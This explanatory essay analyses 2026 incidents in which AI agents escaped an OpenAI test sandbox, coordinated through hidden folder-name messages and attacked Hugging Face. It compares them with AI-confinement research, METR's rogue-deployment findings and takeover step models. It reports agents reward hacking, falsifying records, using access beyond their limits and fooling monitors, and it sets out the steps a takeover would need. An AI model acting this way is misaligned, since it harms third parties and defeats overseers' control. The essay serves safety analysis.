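The known harm from the 2026 incidents amounts to stolen code and data, exposed passwords and the cost of repairs. People who fear a catastrophe worry about what more capable agents could do if they escaped in a similar way. Researchers had argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone could confine a very capable AI, though most imagined a different kind of escape.

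### Keeping an AI in a box

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of AI, used a role-playing game to test an early view that an AI would be easy to confine. On this view, people could keep the AI on an isolated computer, talk to it through a text screen and refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who had to keep talking for at least two hours. The first two gatekeepers both let the AI out, though each had expected to refuse. In three later games for larger sums of money, Yudkowsky won one and lost two.

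Yudkowsky argued that if a person could persuade a gatekeeper to let them out, a more intelligent AI could too. Five games are weak evidence for this, especially as the conversations remain secret. The games do suggest that people overestimate how firmly they would refuse.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They considered isolating it physically, resetting it between questions, and comparing the answers of several oracles. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act but could still be dangerous, partly because an answer can manipulate the person who reads it.

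James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy treated confinement as a computer security problem in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). They warned that testing a system with human-level intelligence might be unsafe, because it could have reasons to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into doing something dangerous. They wanted test environments that could contain an AI even if nobody knew its goals or abilities.

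The 2026 incidents fit the third paper best. OpenAI's agents tampered with their test environment, as that paper had predicted, and got out through software without persuading anyone. The closest match to Yudkowsky's game is AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 tried to persuade a maintainer to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

An oracle only answers questions. Developers have largely abandoned that restriction because an agent with a command line is far more useful. But the idea of comparing several oracles relied on the systems being unable to coordinate, and that assumption still matters. OpenAI's agents coordinated by putting messages in folder names. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general problem in 1973, pointing out that a confined program can leak information through features that nobody built for communication.

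The July agents left their isolated environment because they were stuck on a test, and they kept working on it once outside. Much of the older debate had assumed that an AI would escape because it wanted to be free, and that little could stop it afterwards. Confinement failed sooner than many had expected, against agents that made little effort to hide, but escape left them much further from causing disaster than the thought experiments had suggested.

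### The steps from an accident to a catastrophe

To take lasting control away from people, agents would have to leave the test, stay undetected, obtain their own computing power, survive attempts to shut them down, and pursue an aim that does great harm.

| Step | What OpenAI's agents did in July | What the evidence can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the test | Did so repeatedly, by several routes | Little |
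| Stay undetected | Went unnoticed by OpenAI for days, but not by Hugging Face | Whether they could have hidden from people who were looking |
| Obtain computing power | Ran programs on other organisations' machines | Whether any agent copied a model after 13 July |
| Survive shutdown | Made no known attempt to keep running | What they would have done with a longer-term aim |
| Pursue a very harmful aim | Tried to pass a test | Whether they would do worse in other circumstances |

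The agents stayed undetected mainly because OpenAI wasn't looking. They rarely tried to deceive people, and their traffic had already crashed the package service once.

The agents got further with other people's computers. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of passwords and keys, but that the agents still read one file containing 136 keys. On 19 July, agents also became administrators of a research cluster at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, they used this access to create new connection points that may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet.

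However, the agents used these machines to run small programs, while the models continued to run on OpenAI's processors. To operate independently, an agent would need a copy of its model's weights and enough specialised processors to run them. There is no public evidence that any agent obtained both. When OpenAI stopped a run, the agent stopped too, even if it had programs on other machines.

The agents also showed little interest in their own survival. When Hugging Face revoked their access on 13 July, some of those still running noticed that their passwords had stopped working. METR quotes one that guessed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another that reported the problem on the message board. Other agents had agreed to end their own runs early. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes an agent with a large budget left that let others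 persuade it to submit early so that they could learn how the scorer worked. "Sacrifice rational," it reasoned. It believed it would fail anyway, so it had little to lose, but its decision doesn't suggest a strong drive to stay alive.

The agents' projects outlasted the agents themselves. Some agents had tried to replace the software they were attacking with an easier version, and had failed by 13 July. Cotra says in the same interview that, judging from OpenAI's report, agents running a different model found the earlier agents' notes on 19 July and completed the work. A group could therefore outlast all its members if each generation left enough behind for the next. But the group did not survive a deliberate clean-up in the first hours of 20 July, when OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 stores used for their messages.

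The least certain period is 13 to 19 July, which METR's investigation excluded. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that no public evidence rules out agents having set up a hidden operation inside OpenAI or copied their own weights in those days. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes him as doubting that they did, "because we'd see the fires from space by now". But a hidden operation would presumably avoid causing visible damage. A better reason for doubt is that the agents hadn't tried anything similar in the days for which METR has records. OpenAI also rebuilt the cluster the agents had taken over, but outsiders have only the company's word that it found everything.

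A disaster doesn't always require all five steps. Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. To crash a hospital's systems while looking for a password, an agent would need only to leave its test and reach the wrong target. OpenAI's agents came close to meeting those conditions, because they chose Hugging Face on the grounds that it might be linked to their test, not that damage there would be safe. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports fears of a serious accident much more directly than fears of a takeover.

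The chance of a takeover is the product of the chances of its five steps. If each step has a 10% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. Learning that agents can certainly take the first step raises this to only one in 10,000. But if the July incidents also show that agents are more capable and less restrained than people had thought, the estimates for the other steps should rise too. At 50% for each of the remaining four, the chance of a takeover is about 6%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how two people can agree about what happened in July and disagree enormously about the danger. They may have drawn different conclusions about the steps that no agent attempted.

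### What METR had concluded in May

Two months before the attack, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR looked at the companies' most capable internal models and private information on how staff used them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating or keep it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

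AI agents could complete software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

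METR also tested the monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how an evil version of Claude could start a rogue deployment without getting caught. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought.

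What happened in July largely supports METR's view of what agents could do, although it was not quite a rogue deployment. OpenAI's staff had started the runs and knew the agents existed, but they didn't know what the agents were doing. This distinction matters more for shutdown than for harm. OpenAI could stop the agents by ending its own tests, but hundreds of agents on authorised runs still attacked another company.

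METR's judgement about detection also held, since the agents' activity did not withstand a serious investigation on 19 and 20 July. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI's earlier responses, in June and early July, had not led it to deal with the message board, even though the agents hadn't hidden it. A company able to find a rogue deployment can still miss one because its staff don't recognise what they see.

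There has been less reason to rely on chains of thought for monitoring since May, because a monitor that read only GPT-6 Astra's reasoning missed most of the model's deliberate errors. Monitors that also read actions are better at catching open attacks, but an agent preparing a hidden operation might have little reason to attack openly.

The July agents' motives are harder to interpret. Some agents gathered access that might be useful to the group later, which goes beyond cheating on a single task. But they worked on a timescale of days, and their plans ultimately concerned the scorer. That falls short of seeking long-term power, so METR's statement from May would probably still be true of the July agents.

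### How serious experts think it was

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, meaning that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get round technical controls, work together through forbidden channels and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The attack clearly established that agents can do all three.

Cotra went much further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post published two days after METR's report. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. In a typical reward hack from that time, a single agent edited a test so that it would pass, or opened an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. Many people quoted Cotra without the comparison. Her figure described how far agents' behaviour had moved from those hacks towards a takeover,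 not the chance that a takeover would happen.

She measures the distance by the number of agents, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their unwanted goals are, and how much they deceive. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. She expects them to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The takeover would come later, if at all. The hidden agents would draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its AI development. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

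The estimate assumes that further change will be of the same kind as the change so far, but agents can become more numerous and cooperative without acquiring an aim that outlasts their tasks. Its starting point is also uncertain, because it includes only the reward hacks that outsiders had heard about. OpenAI's agents had been building message boards since at least May, and one of its employees said that related incidents had been happening for a while. If so, some of the apparent jump came from disclosure, so behaviour was changing more slowly than it seemed.

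Cotra concedes that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. This doesn't reassure her much, because she thinks they could easily have been sneaky if they had focused on human investigators instead of an automated scorer. That is plausible, given how much work they put into falsifying records. But an investigator who can change methods is harder to fool than a fixed program, and the agents didn't manage to fool even the program in the period METR studied.

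The cooperation alarmed other people in the industry. According to Platformer, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that AI systems may coordinate better and much faster than people. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, said companies should act as if the attack had happened to them, however severe their own incidents were. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies had asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. Some investors dismissed such talk as an attempt by the leading companies to shape regulation in their own favor.

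The swarm was less united than some of these reactions imply. Besides the agents that declined to take part, OpenAI found some that took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. These few agents failed to prevent the attack, so an operator can't rely on them, but they are evidence against the idea that copies of a model will automatically share one aim.

Some people who take the danger seriously were not surprised. According to Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, AI developers had long expected such an incident, and this was an open secret among them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new. Anyone who had fully expected it has no reason to become much more worried now. People who had thought such an attack impossible or decades away should change their minds most.

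The sceptics point to the agents' narrow aim, the limited harm and the recovery. Bernstein, a security expert quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, calls the "rogue AI narrative" "definitely overblown", but also describes the speed of the attack as "a massive shift in offensive capabilities". According to Dubach, Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents had reached, all apparently connected to hacking tests. Hugging Face also removed the intruders without knowing whose they were. This is good evidence against the most dramatic accounts of July, but weaker evidence about later models.

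A person can reject talk of a takeover and still expect things to get worse. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that nobody has a clear plan for all the risks and expects more incidents of this type, a prediction that requires no assumption about what agents want.

### Two lessons from a near miss

Other industries have long had to interpret accidents that stopped short of disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in its booster rockets. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the way through a seal, and managers called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. The damage showed that the engineers didn't understand the system, so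 the remaining two thirds could not count as a margin of safety.

People easily overlook the role of luck when things turn out well. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, some of them from NASA, to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. The participants rated the manager about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong.

Like Challenger's seals, OpenAI's sandbox was not supposed to leak, so the small amount of harm does not show how well it worked. The comparison is limited, however, because the seals failed completely in the same way that they had earlier failed in part, whereas a takeover would require agents to do things that none of them tried in July.

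A near miss can also show that a defence works, but one success is weak evidence. Suppose that every possible failure rate seems equally likely at first. After the defence has stopped one attack, a standard rule of probability still puts the chance that it fails against the next at one in three. That chance falls to one in 12 after ten successes in a row and to about 1% after 100. The rule assumes that later attacks are no harder to stop, which is unlikely when the attackers keep improving.

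Both lessons can be right. To use invented figures, suppose that before July somebody expected agents to make one serious attack every ten years and thought half of such attacks would succeed, giving one success every 20 years. Afterwards, they expect five attacks a year but think only a third will succeed. Their opinion of the defences has improved, yet they now expect a successful attack about every seven months, because the rise in expected attacks far outweighs the fall in the success rate.

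Hugging Face successfully cut off the agents' access, but only after they had taken data. Many runs ended suddenly on 12 July, but as far as anyone knows, this was not the result of a defence. The attack stayed short of catastrophe mostly because the agents weren't attempting one. It did not really test the defences needed to stop a takeover, such as protection for the weights and the ability to shut down agents that resist.

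### What a series of incidents would have to show

A single incident can't show which of these readings is right, but a series could. METR already grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits and by what it did to avoid detection. If newer models scored higher on both measures under similar conditions, that would support the view that danger is close. The most worrying evidence would be an agent taking one of the steps missing in July, such as copying a model's weights, trying to keep running after its task had ended, or hiding from people when no test score depended on it.

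The reassuring reading would gain support if agents kept trying to get out, operators' own monitors stopped them earlier each time, before they reached anyone outside, and this continued as the models became more capable. A lack of disasters alone would not be enough, because an attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the defences, such as the agent running out of budget or a stranger happening to be suspicious.

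A public list of incidents is a poor guide to either trend because it leaves out whatever nobody noticed. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "highly fortunate" that the agents hacked Hugging Face, because otherwise nobody would know about OpenAI's internal failures. This is slightly overstated, since the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and would have reached its staff anyway, but the public might well have heard nothing. Incidents with outside victims are therefore more likely to become known. The hidden operation that Cotra fears would leave no victim to report it, so years without a known case would be weak evidence that none had happened.

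Exercises like the one at Anthropic avoid part of this problem, because the people running them know about every attempt, including those the monitors miss. A company could repeat such an exercise with each new model, let the model play the intruder in a sealed copy of its systems, and publish how far it got. If successive models kept failing at the same step, that would be much better evidence of safety than a year without known incidents. The company would also find out if models began to get past that step, without waiting for a real attempt.
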